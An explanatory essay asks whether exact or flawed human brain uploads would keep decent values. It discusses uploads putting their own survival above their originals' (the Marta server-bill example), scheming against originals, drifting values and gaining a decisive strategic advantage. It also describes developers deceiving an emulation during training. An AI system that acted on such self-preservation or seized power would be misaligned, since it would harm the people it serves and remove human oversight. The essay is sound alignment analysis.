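# Whether an exact human upload would be aligned, and whether errors in an upload would produce harmful values

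## What an upload is and what it would mean for one to be aligned

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The biological person it copies is called its original. Nobody has made a human upload, and the first is "likely a few decades away", according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Uploads matter to people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because a powerful program that began as a copy of a decent person might be safer than one that had to get its values from engineers.

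*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the account of the technology on which later work builds, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

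An exact upload is one that, given the same inputs, would behave as its original would over any length of time. This is probably impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which a tiny initial difference grows until two nearly identical systems behave differently. They suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the copy does only what the original might have done. A damaged upload fails that standard because of errors in scanning, modelling or running.

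Engineers could declare an upload successful well before it was exact. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of achievements, an "individual brain emulation" must have activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, and must keep most of the original's memories and skills. The criterion does not mention values, so a copy that had lost one scruple and kept everything else might well pass.

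### Scanning and functional modelling

Making an upload takes a scan and a functional model. The scan records the state of one brain, including which neurons connect to which, through what synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and how strongly. The functional model is the set of rules by which neurons compute and change. The scan is static, so running the brain it records requires the model. Without a scan, the model could at best run a generic human brain, not a particular person's.

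Current scanning methods work on dead tissue. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces the boundary of each neuron, and people correct its mistakes. Unless someone finds a nondestructive method, the original will be dead before the upload runs. Teams have completed maps for very small animals. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The largest human sample at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

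Electron microscopy also shows shapes but very little chemistry. It can locate a synapse without revealing which receptors it contains, and these help determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, keeps chemical labels in place and may supply some of the missing information. Much of the rest has to come from recordings of living brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers can hope to map ever larger brains, but nobody expects to record every neuron of a working mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. The makers of a human upload would therefore have to infer what a neuron does from its structure, which remains an unsolved problem.

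Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that builders could reproduce a brain's behaviour from a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules that govern them, without understanding the brain as a whole. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, this is convenient for alignment, because the original's values could come across without anyone having to define them. It is also worrying, because the builders might be unable to tell from the finished program which values had come across.

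### Forward dynamics and update rules

Sandberg and Bostrom write a system as a state x that evolves step by step under a rule f and inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). For a brain it helps to split the state in two. Let v stand for the fast part, the voltages and firing of the neurons at a given moment, and w for the slow part, the connections and their strengths. Then:

v(t+1) = f(I(t), v(t), w(t))

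w(t+1) = h(v(t), w(t))

The function f gives the forward dynamics, which describe how neurons respond to input over milliseconds to seconds. The function h gives the update rules, which describe how neurons and their connections change over minutes to weeks. These changes underlie learning and memory. A scan supplies the starting value of w but not h.

Forward dynamics are better understood than update rules. Physiologists have had working equations for electrical signals in neurons for decades. Update rules depend on slower chemical processes, such as building new proteins. They are hard to measure because researchers must follow a synapse in living tissue for days, and the sharpest microscopes work only on dead tissue.

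Many models therefore leave h out and hold w fixed, and the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes today's brain models as largely static. A copy of a person with w fixed could still think for seconds or perhaps minutes, because activity circulating among the neurons can sustain a train of thought, much as people hold a telephone number in mind while they dial it. But that activity would not change the connections, so although the copy could repeat a name it had just heard, it would soon lose all trace of it.

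Zanichelli and colleagues include full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, among their minimum conditions for calling a model a brain emulation. They add that a model could meet every condition and still be unfaithful. The best existing simulations reproduce some simple behaviours of worms and flies, but none scores highly on every dimension the researchers rate.

For anyone concerned with values, slightly wrong update rules may be worse than missing ones. A copy without update rules would be frozen and plainly broken, but a copy with a small error in h could talk like its original on the first day, satisfy every friend who questioned it, and become a different person over a month of learning. The definition of an exact upload therefore has to cover any length of time, and a test on the first day could not establish exactness.

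### How uploads became a safety proposal

Emulation was originally motivated by goals other than safety. Sandberg and Bostrom list its value for neuroscience, the economic impact of copyable brains, the prospect of backup copies of people, and what it might reveal about the philosophy of mind. They mention AI as a field that might use partial results. The workshop behind their roadmap put off discussing ethics and social consequences. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then treated uploading as one of several routes to minds far more capable than ours. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of the book for an online discussion, cautions that a lower-fidelity copy might manage some human tasks while being alien in other respects, which bears directly on safety.

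*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) records a May 2024 meeting in Berkeley, where the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, brought together about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders to discuss neurotechnology for safe AI. The organisers reasoned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, now looked likely to arrive early, and that faster work on uploads might produce aligned software in time to reduce the danger. A working group that included Sandberg noted the potential of uploads to be "aligned by default". Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that a successful emulation should have the same values as biological humans, so its makers would not have to specify them. She worried about value drift, the gradual change of an agent's values through experience, self-modification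 or selection among copies.

Some neuroscientists close to this work are more cautious. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, write that a naive copy of the human brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths, and that even choosing Gandhi as the template would raise hard questions about identity and values. They would rather build particular traits, such as the capacity for cooperation, into AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AI developers would exploit the partial knowledge of the brain that comes before uploads. It accepts that uploads themselves would probably be worth the risk, given the risk from AGI.

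Zanichelli and colleagues list easier alignment among the motives for work in the field, but their report expressly leaves out the preservation of personality, which the safety argument depends on.

### Aligned with the original, aligned with humanity

The phrase "aligned by default" doesn't specify whom the upload is aligned with. An upload is aligned with its original if it wants what the original wants, including the original's own welfare. It is aligned with humanity if it acts in ways that people in general would accept, even when it has great power over them.

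A party boss might want his faction to rule permanently and its opponents to be imprisoned, but have always lacked the means to achieve this. His upload would want the same things and look after him loyally, so it would be very well aligned with him. If it gained the means, though, it would imprison his opponents. Conversely, an error that weakened the upload's desire to rule would make it a worse copy but quite possibly a safer one.

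Alignment with the original and alignment with humanity also require different evidence. Judging the first means comparing the upload with the original. The second depends partly on how the person would behave with enormous power, which hardly any original has ever had. Knowing that a copy is perfect doesn't tell us how it would use that power unless we know how the original would.

### Three separate claims

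Three claims tend to run together in arguments for and against uploads:

1. The inheritance claim: an exact upload is aligned without further work, because it keeps its original's values.
2. The error claim: random errors in an upload would rarely produce a malicious agent.
3. The power claim: an upload could gain a decisive strategic advantage whatever its values.

If "aligned" means aligned with the original, the inheritance claim is close to true by definition, though wishes about oneself are a complication (a copied wish to survive may be a wish for the copy to survive). If it means aligned with humanity, a defender must also show that the original's values were acceptable and would remain so under new conditions. Exactness does little to establish the second point, because it guarantees only the same response to the same inputs, and an upload's inputs would differ from its original's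 almost from the moment it started. Mineault and colleagues make a similar point with identical twins, who share their genes but can lead very different lives.

The claim about errors depends on what "random" and "rarely" mean. Missing an occasional synapse during scanning is a random error, but a mistake in the update rules is not, because it would affect every neuron of the relevant type in every upload that ran on the same model. The claim should also specify what "rarely" is a proportion of, because someone who runs a thousand copies of one damaged upload has a thousand agents with the same fault.

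Most of all, the claim depends on what counts as malicious. Suppose an upload manages the drug supply for a group of hospitals. A malicious upload withholds insulin because it wants patients to suffer, and falsifies the stock records to hide it. An indifferent upload lets insulin run out wherever delivery is expensive; it has nothing against the patients but doesn't care what happens to them. A disinhibited upload, one that has lost restraint over its impulses, may want the patients to be well but cancel a contract in a fit of temper and regret it an hour later. An upload with an incapacity mixes up the orders.

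Patients might die in every case, but only malice and indifference allow an agent to pursue a harmful course steadily and competently for months. "Harmful values" therefore means aims or indifference that would lead a capable agent to do serious harm to others. To produce a malicious agent, an error would have to create or release a wish to harm and leave the ability to plan intact. An error might produce indifference just by removing something. So the error claim could be true as it stands even if damaged uploads that cared about nobody were fairly common. Anyone who offers it as reassurance should defend the wider version, that random errors would rarely produce harmful values of either kind.

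A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's book, is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to. The power claim is that an upload could gain such a lead, though a scrupulous one might decline to. Establishing the claim would require describing a route to power that both a kind upload and a cruel one could follow, and showing that an upload following it would outpace rivals, including states, other uploads and ordinary AI. That would depend largely on how fast and how cheaply an upload could run.

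None of these claims follows from another. Exact uploads could keep all of their originals' values even if errors regularly made damaged uploads malicious. An exact upload of the party boss could be dangerous even if errors were harmless. The inheritance claim and the error claim could both hold, or both fail, even if uploads were too slow and expensive to dominate anybody. But the power claim affects how much certainty the error claim needs. If no upload can get far ahead of everyone else, other people and their institutions have some chance of containing a malicious one, so it may be enough that errors rarely produce malice. If an upload can get far ahead, a single malicious one might be a catastrophe, so the chance of errors producing malice would have to be very close to zero.

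## The argument that an exact copy keeps its original's values

The claim that an exact upload is aligned without further work begins with a short argument:

1. A person's values are dispositions, meaning settled tendencies to choose, feel and judge in particular ways.
2. The organisation of the person's brain, including its update rules, fixes those dispositions.
3. An exact upload has the same organisation as its original had at the moment of the scan.
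4. Therefore the upload starts with its original's values.

If the argument works, the makers of an upload don't have to spell out values such as fairness or happiness, as they would for a machine designed from the ground up. Eth (2017) calls that task Herculean in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*.

The claim that an exact copy keeps its original's values adds little to the definition of an exact copy. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, quotes a respondent who made this point. The respondent wrote that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would go on expressing enthusiasm "by definition of faithful emulation". By the same reasoning, an upload of someone who dreaded uploading would be appalled to find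 that it had been uploaded.

### Dispositions and consciousness

For the purposes of safety, it is enough that an upload acts as its original would, even if caring about a person takes more than that. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that a human brain emulation isn't necessarily conscious, unless one takes the functionalist view that consciousness depends only on what a system does. A conscious emulation also isn't necessarily the same person as its original. An upload of a devoted nurse might therefore feel nothing, but it would still sit up at night with a frightened patient, because the nurse would have done so.

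People's dispositions also conflict. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish he wouldn't smoke, and his upload would inherit both the craving and the wish. Deciding which is his real value requires a theory of values, which copying doesn't provide.

### How much of the body and brain to copy

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects to the idea that a person's values are all in the brain. The rest of the body regulates its temperature, balances its blood sugar and fights tumours without the person knowing, and Miller proposes that alignment researchers should treat these as goals too. They can conflict with what the person wants. For example, a girl with anorexia may want to avoid eating while her body is signalling that her heart will soon fail. An upload that copied only the brain would leave out the body's goals.

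This objection to the inheritance claim only partly succeeds. The liver clears toxins, but that isn't something the original wants, except in the weak sense that a thermostat can be said to want a warm room. So an upload without a liver hasn't lost any of the original's wishes.

The body's influence on the brain is harder to dismiss. The gut alone contains 200 to 600 million neurons, and hunger, pain and hormones affect how people treat one another from hour to hour. An exact upload would respond to these signals as its original would, but someone would have to supply them. Zanichelli and colleagues think a virtual body could do this, and compare the connection to a cochlear implant. The connection would have to carry bodily signals such as hormones, as well as light and sound. They leave open whether a faithful emulation needs the whole body and nervous system or only the brain.

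Suppose a father is gentle except when he is hungry. Without signals from a stomach, his upload might always be gentle, or it might feel constantly starved and never be gentle. In both cases his dispositions would be intact, but he would treat his children differently than before. Miller also remarks that for people living on servers, the servers would be their bodies. Someone who used to protect their body by looking both ways before crossing the road would now worry about the servers' power supply.

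Builders also have to decide how much of the brain counts as its organisation. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is an online discussion of a plan to make human uploads before 2040. In it, the plan's author, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), gives the usual argument for ignoring most of the brain's chemistry. On this argument, people react quickly and their neurons must respond faster still, which leaves no time for chemicals to drift any distance, so thinking must happen in the membranes and synapses. A reader replied that most of what we care about takes minutes, not seconds. This seems especially true of values such as loyalty to a friend, which shows itself over years. Dalrymple estimated a chance of about 30 percent that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be an obstacle.

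Lisa Thiergart, another participant, says the case for an upload's alignment depends on how faithful the upload is. Another worry in the discussion is that builders might get a "humanish" system, which looks and behaves like a person but works differently inside. Small errors in the copy could matter a great deal if values are fragile, meaning that losing one component spoils the rest.

### Weak and strong upload sufficiency

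Even if a copy starts with its original's values, it might not look after the original. Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) distinguishes two claims about whether it would. *Weak upload sufficiency* is the claim that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. *Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that near-perfect alignment between them is possible. The emulation might even act purely on the wishes its original had before uploading, and give its own welfare no special weight.

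Wyeth is confident of the weak claim. If an emulation of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person came to run the world, he expects that it would protect its original and try to improve her life. If its successors later turned on her, that would be an unintended failure on its part. His grounds are mostly introspective. He cares about future versions of himself whatever they run on, and he thinks that as an emulation he would be sentimental about his original and wouldn't scheme against him, even while thinking much faster. He allows that an emulation might go insane if its owners ran it at 10,000 times normal speed. It might also try to steal its original's life, which it would remember as its own, if the original forced it to work constantly for no reward.

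This is thin evidence, since it is one man's prediction about himself, and he would like to live in a world of emulations. But the weak claim requires very little. Most people probably have some fondness for the person they were last year, and a copy's original is at first almost identical to the copy's own past self.

Wyeth accepts the strong claim only for a few people, who he thinks are sentimental enough that their emulations would serve them like slaves in nearly all circumstances. No law of nature forces people to cooperate with their own emulations, and torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original.

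He also expects that, without countermeasures, an emulation made in a single upload will drift away from its original's state of mind and would have to keep studying the original to know what she wants. Wyeth suspects that strong sufficiency usually decays into weak sufficiency, or sometimes into something worse. The drift would happen sooner if emulations think faster than people. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that they might typically think about 1,000 times faster. At that rate, a copy would live through more than eighty years in a calendar month.

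A reader of Wyeth's essay said that his own values had changed within ten years of living at ordinary speed. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes. The reader called this mostly a tautology, because people judge the change by the values they have afterwards. He seems to be right as far as the original is concerned, because the original hasn't changed along with the copy and may be horrified by what the copy is delighted to have become.

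### One home and one bank account

Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper named Marta copies herself with a scanning method that leaves her alive. The copy runs on a rented server and talks to her through a speaker. Both remember buying the house, and both know the password to the bank account, which holds $60,000.

Marta and her copy agree about a great deal. Both want fewer children to die of malaria, and neither cares which of them sends the donation. Both want Marta's daughter Ines to finish nursing school, and they set aside $20,000 for the fees without discussion. In the same week, Marta learns that she needs a $40,000 heart operation, and the server company asks for $40,000 to renew the contract and says it will delete the copy if it isn't paid.

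Marta has always wanted to live long enough to meet her grandchildren. She thinks of this wish as "I want to live", and her copy has the same thought, but in the copy's thought "I" refers to the copy. Philosophers call such wishes indexical, because what they are about depends on who has them.

Write V(w, i) for how good an outcome w is from the standpoint of a person i. It has three parts:

V(w, i) = A(w) + N(w) + S(w, i)

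A covers impersonal aims such as ending malaria, N covers care for named others such as Ines, and S covers aims that refer to oneself. Exact copying duplicates the whole function, but the original puts herself (o) in the place of i, and the copy puts itself (c) there. Subtracting one from the other gives:

V(w, o) − V(w, c) = S(w, o) − S(w, c)

If Marta and the copy agree on the facts, any disagreement comes from S. Suppose each gives 10 points to her own survival, 3 to the other's, and 6 to Ines finishing her course. Paying for the operation and the fees is then worth 16 to Marta and 9 to the copy, while paying for the server and the fees is worth 9 to Marta and 16 to the copy. Weak upload sufficiency holds, because the copy gives Marta's survival some value, but the copy would still rather pay for the server. If each valued the other's survival at 10, the two options would be worth the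 same to both of them, and they could toss a coin. Only a copy that valued Marta's survival above its own, as the ambitious form of strong sufficiency requires, would reliably pay for the operation.

An exact copy could still come into conflict with its original, because the copy runs on a computer and the original doesn't. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", while allowing it to behave as a human who is running on a computer. Such an emulation would want its server bill paid, and more accurate copying wouldn't change that.

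The law is of little help so far. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation would be bound by a contract it did not sign, and the same question would apply to Marta's mortgage. *3. Uploading*, an essay by Roger Dearnaley, proposes that an original and all her copies share one vote and one set of rights. That would stop people from gaining extra votes by copying themselves, but Dearnaley says somebody would still have to write the rules for dividing the share.

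Wyeth thinks aims that refer to oneself are natural to any agent that has to reason about its own mistakes and limits. For example, he wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years, and it wouldn't be enough for him that somebody solved them. An original can avoid this problem by "re-centering" such a wish on her emulation, so that she counts the emulation's success as her own. If Marta could do that, she might accept the server contract and let the copy meet her grandchildren, but many people couldn't. A perfectly selfless altruist wouldn't need to, but Wyeth concedes that her like-minded friends might then serve her purposes as well as her upload would.

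### Humans are not aligned with one another

Dearnaley's main objection is that having human values does not make someone aligned with everyone else. He has seen people assume that humans must be aligned with human values because they have them, and he calls this "flat out, dangerously false". He gives the example of Joseph Stalin, whose human values did not benefit the citizens of Russia. If people were aligned with one another, they would never have needed locks or police. Dearnaley says that serving other people's desires is rare enough to have its own name, love. By his standard, which even good parents don't meet, a truly aligned agent would have no self-interest and would want to survive only so that it could keep helping.

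He concludes that uploads can't be trusted with superhuman abilities. He thinks society would need an aligned superintelligence to police them, so the alignment problem would have to be solved before uploading, rather than through it as some people hope. He considers uploading without such a superintelligence more dangerous than AI without uploading.

Dearnaley is right to reject the assumption, but his standard is sainthood, and an ordinary person can want humanity to survive without being a saint. Marta would miss her daughter, her neighbours and the people who run her favourite bakery if they died. Her copy would miss them too, so it wouldn't need selfless devotion to mankind to leave them alive. Dearnaley grants that most people have a working conscience and are less badly misaligned than a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that would turn everything, including people, into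 paperclips. An ordinary person's values are a large improvement on those of a machine with no regard for people.

The reply doesn't establish much beyond survival, though. A commenter on Wyeth's essay describes a charming executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and ancestors who wanted communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. A ruler with such values might keep humanity alive in conditions worse than death. Wyeth answers that society should emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent majority can restrain the rest as it does now. This would work only while no upload got far ahead of the others. Dearnaley fears that someone with Stalin's morals could upgrade himself faster than anyone else.

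Wyeth and Dearnaley also disagree partly because they mean different things by alignment. Wyeth doesn't believe "human values" are a single thing an AI could be aligned to, and advocates only aligning one agent with one person. By that standard, a faithful upload of Stalin could be a success.

### Emulation compared with other routes to AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares emulation with other kinds of AI. He weighs three supposed benefits of emulation and has doubts about each, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of the book for an online reading group.

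| Supposed benefit | Bostrom's doubts |
|---|---|
| People understand better how an emulation would perform | They know less about how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers could design an AI to be understandable |
| Emulations would inherit human values | This might take higher fidelity than making a useful worker, and humans are often not very nice |
| The rise to superhuman ability might be slower | It isn't clear why it would be, and a slow rise makes several competing powers more likely, which he thinks bad |

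Fidelity is a particular problem for the duplication argument, which assumes an exact copy. A company selling emulated bookkeepers would have good reason to stop improving them once they could do the work, whether or not they shared their originals' scruples.

Bostrom also argues that emulations might only postpone the main danger. If ordinary AI can eventually become more powerful than any emulation, the world would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then of AI. Emulations might make the second transition safer, because they would already be fast and numerous and so harder to overwhelm. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but its effect on the total risk is unclear.

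Eth is more hopeful. He compares AI designed from scratch, "neuromorphic" AI that borrows some principles from the brain, and the emulation of a particular person, and sketches a curve of how safe he expects AI to be as it more closely resembles a human brain. He expects safety to fall at first, because brain-like systems are messier and harder to align with any chosen values. Close to a full copy, he expects it to rise steeply, because the copy would have compassion and other human values. The curve looks like a J, with neuromorphic AI at the bottom. It is based on Eth's judgement and not on measurements. If he is right, a project that aims for an upload and stops somewhat short may end up with the most dangerous kind of AI.

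Eth would rather have uploads than biological people manage the second transition. Uploads could think faster, and if their makers chose especially intelligent and ethical originals, they would be "the very agents" one would want working on safe AI. He expects early uploads to be more ethical than average, because more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than someone worse. Psychologists could also screen them for antisocial tendencies, but have no established way to screen an AI designed from scratch. The uploads might change their values by modifying themselves, but Eth presumes they would avoid becoming people they didn't want to be.

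This depends heavily on who chooses the people to upload. Eth admits that unethical people might have the means to upload themselves, and that if uploads became cheap labour, the market would select for profitable workers more strongly than any committee would select for good ones. Another commenter on Wyeth's essay warned that a plan to pick uploads for their philosophical competence would over-represent atheists, and that much of humanity would object. A person's record of good conduct also comes from ordinary life, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cautions that an emulated brain might be less moral than its original because its environment and abilities would be so different.

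### Making an upload serve its developers

Developers who didn't want to rely on the original's values might try to change the upload's. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that doing so would very probably wrong it. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind makes in 2080. Whenever Emma makes a choice the company dislikes, its engineers erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. The engineers let her believe she has escaped, to see what she does. They induce stress and fear whenever she has unwelcome thoughts, until she stops having them. By her first limited release, she has spent about ten million subjective years on this stage of training alone, within two calendar years.

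Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They argue that a developer would have to answer all ten charges, but they don't claim that aligning such a mind ethically is impossible. Their case doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious, because they think her treatment would need to be justified even if there were only a 1 percent chance that her interests matter as much as a human's.

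OpenMind makes Emma by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers rather than copying one person, so she starts out incoherent and the engineers have to train her into a working mind. An exact upload would have a working mind from the start, but it would also have plans of its own. Marta's copy, for example, knows what a bookkeeper earns and would expect to be paid.

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind couldn't get Emma's consent before the training that shapes her willingness to give it. An exact upload would reduce this difficulty, because the original could agree beforehand and the copy would remember agreeing. But consent also has to be informed, and the tests work only if the upload doesn't know about them. The upload might also change its mind once the work began.

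Developers might want to make an upload that enjoys serving them. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft whose designers gave it a heartfelt desire to plunge into the sun. They doubt that creating it would be innocent, and add that OpenMind couldn't give Emma such desires from the outset. An exact upload already has its original's desires. If developers replaced them with a love of unpaid bookkeeping, the upload would no longer be exact, and the developers would lose the assurance that exactness gave them. They would also give the upload a reason to resist. In Wyeth's example of an emulation that schemes, the original had made it work constantly for no reward.

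### What "trivially aligned" can mean

An exact upload is trivially aligned in the sense that, when it starts, it has its original's impersonal aims, cares about the same people, and wants for itself what the original wants for herself. This is true even if the original is a torturer.

An exact upload would start with its original's values, but it might still put its own welfare ahead of the original's, have different values after a subjective century, or be dangerous to other people. This depends on the person copied and on how the upload lives. Whoever chooses the original is in effect choosing the upload's initial values, and would have to judge them largely from how that person had behaved in an ordinary human life.

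## How an error in a brain could become a harmful value

Uploading a decent person guarantees that the upload starts with decent values only if the copy is exact. Real copies will contain mistakes, and a mistake might make the upload stammer, lose some memories, or stop caring whether other people live. The likelihood of each outcome depends partly on the kind of mistake.

### Four kinds of error

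Independent noise affects many connections separately, with no pattern. For example, the scanner might read one synapse as slightly too strong and its neighbour as slightly too weak. A systematic bias shifts everything of one type in the same direction. A missing component is a part or process that the model leaves out. An upload with wrong update rules can start out correct and then learn incorrectly.

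Random noise is probably the mildest kind of error, because much of it cancels out. Suppose a neuron adds up signals from n synapses of equal strength, and the scan gets each strength wrong by a random fraction of typical size s. The total is wrong by a fraction of about s/√n. With 10,000 synapses and errors of 10 percent, that comes to 0.1 percent. But if the model makes every synapse 10 percent too strong, the total is 10 percent too high however many synapses there are. Real neurons also benefit less from averaging, because they balance excitation against inhibition, and a small error in either total can be large compared with the difference between them.

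Receptors are a likely source of bias. If a scan doesn't identify them, modellers might assume a standard mix for each type of neuron. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple guesses that the brain has at least dozens of membrane proteins different enough to change how neurons process information. He gives about a 70 percent chance that they will be an obstacle.

Modellers could also miss a whole process. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the neurons that trigger the release of breast milk. During suckling they fire together every few minutes, although neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. Physiologists took about twenty years to explain this. A 2008 model attributes it to chemicals that the cells release from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive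 signals. Even a perfect wiring diagram would not show that link. If affection or guilt depends on a similar process, modellers could leave it out without noticing.

Byrnes's example of slow learning is food poisoning. People come to dislike a new food if they feel sick a few hours after trying it, but not if they feel sick within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found two chemical processes that seem to explain the delay. Both start within half an hour of a new taste. One subsides after about three hours and the other after about eight. A modeller who assumed that neurons respond only to the last few seconds would miss both. An upload with a similar fault might never connect a joke it made at lunch with a friend's silence at dinner, and so keep making it.

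*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical assessment from 2026, argues that brains tolerate errors in forward dynamics better than errors in update rules. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, but antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. The author expects an upload with slightly wrong update rules to resemble the original person after long-term drug use, "recognizably similar but with altered learning, emotional regulation, and personality". Wrong rules might also push an upload into states that no biological brain can reach, in which case evidence from patients would be of little use in predicting its behaviour.

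Injuries, mutations and drugs resemble some of these errors more than others:

| Error in an upload | Nearest natural case | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Scattered loss of cells or connections | Disease usually hits some regions harder than others |
| Systematic bias | A drug that acts on one type of receptor, or a mutation | Most drugs wear off, and a brain with a mutation develops around it from before birth |
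| Missing component | A stroke, tumour or wound | An injury destroys everything in one place, while a gap in the model removes one thing everywhere |
| Wrong update rules | Long-term drug use, or a mutation that affects learning | A living brain can partly adapt, but an upload could adapt only by using the faulty rules |

The 2026 assessment suggests that people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their update rules, so researchers might work out the rules once and reuse them in every upload, along with any mistakes. This possibility weakens a proposal from a 2010 debate on the online forum LessWrong about whether to pursue emulation. The opening post proposed uploading 1,000 engineers, psychologists, philosophers and others, so that if some turned out to be sociopaths, the rest could stop them. That is a reasonable precaution against choosing a few bad originals, but it wouldn't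 help if a mistake in the shared rules weakened every upload's conscience.

### Why random damage should seldom produce a competent villain

Malice of the competent kind requires two things at once. Let H be the event that an error gives an upload a wish to harm people, and C the event that the upload can still function competently. Then:

P(H and C) = P(H) × P(C | H)

For random errors, both factors are probably small. To keep wanting to hurt someone, an agent has to understand what would hurt them and find the prospect attractive through weeks of preparation. Scattered misreadings of synapses are unlikely to produce all of this from scratch. Damage severe enough to overturn what a person wants would usually also impair memory, attention or the ability to predict other people, and planning such harm requires all three.

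Errors in an upload are similar to typing errors in a woman's will. Typing errors may misspell her daughter's name or make the will void, but they seldom result in her house going to a relative she disliked.

Byrnes imagines an upload that works perfectly but that nobody understands. He supposes that if someone changes random bits of it, it "mostly just breaks". He thinks this is good for safety, because people couldn't easily make such an upload more powerful.

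One commenter in the LessWrong debate argued that people designing AI from scratch will be tempted to save time by neglecting safety, because they can still get a powerful system. The commenter considered emulation closer to all-or-nothing, because a copy that works at all should have motives fairly close to the intended ones. Developers might still accept some "emulation brain damage", but the commenter judged this less severe than the equivalent compromise in AI. The comment offered no data, but its reasoning is sensible. The same scan supplies the upload's skills and its values, so some of the accuracy needed to copy the skills should also help to copy the values.

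The argument is strongest for independent noise. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values, which is about the smallest possible change and produces the worst possible result. The essay also acknowledges that small changes usually have small effects, particularly if values vary smoothly. A brain probably has no single sign that could be flipped, but a modeller could mistake inhibition for excitation throughout a circuit.

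Most people who are uploaded will have wanted to hurt somebody at some time, so an error in the upload might only have to remove whatever restrained that wish.

### Losing a concern or a restraint

An upload can do steady, competent harm without wanting to hurt anyone. In the formula for the values of Marta the bookkeeper, an error that set A (impersonal aims) and N (care for named others) to zero would not give the upload a new aim. It would still want to keep its server running, but would no longer mind hurting people who got in the way.

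Suppose an uploaded copy of Marta runs the payroll for a furniture firm, but its makers left out whatever made other people's distress unpleasant to her. Its memory and arithmetic still work. It notices that paying wages two weeks late would earn the firm $900 in interest, so it pays them late every month and apologizes politely. Marta also wanted to please her employers, but her sympathy for the staff would have stopped her from paying them late.

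A defender of the error claim could reply that decent behavior has several causes. Marta pays people on time out of sympathy, but also out of habit, fear of embarrassment and a belief that she owes it to them. If the copy lost one of these, the others might still lead it to pay on time. That is plausible for familiar duties, but habit would be less help with a choice Marta had never faced, such as whether to delete a slower copy of herself to free up memory.

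An upload that loses self-restraint is usually less dangerous than one that loses its concern for others, because it may still want to repair the harm it causes. But it could still do a lot of harm quickly if it had access to, for example, a bank's payment system.

An error that caused one of these losses could more plausibly leave an upload competent than one that created a new and elaborate wish to harm. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain have behaved badly while still doing well on intelligence tests. If the parts of the brain that support concern for others are even partly separate from those that support planning, an upload with a missing component could lose that concern and still be able to plan.

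### Keeping whatever works

A project that makes uploads will discard the ones that can't talk or work, adjust the process and try again, so the uploads it keeps won't be a random sample of its attempts. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* doesn't discuss how this would affect the uploads' values, but simple arithmetic shows the danger.

The following numbers are invented. A project makes 1,000 damaged uploads, and tests only whether they function.

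| | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot function | 900 | 0 |
| Function, with values intact | 90 | 90 |
| Function, with harmful values | 10 | 10 |
| Share that function with harmful values | 1% | 10% |

Screening removes the 900 failures but leaves the same ten dangerous uploads, so they make up a larger share of those that remain. The conjunction argument shows that P(H and C) may be small. But someone about to run an upload that has passed the test needs to know P(H | C), which is P(H and C) divided by P(C) and could be much larger if few damaged uploads function.

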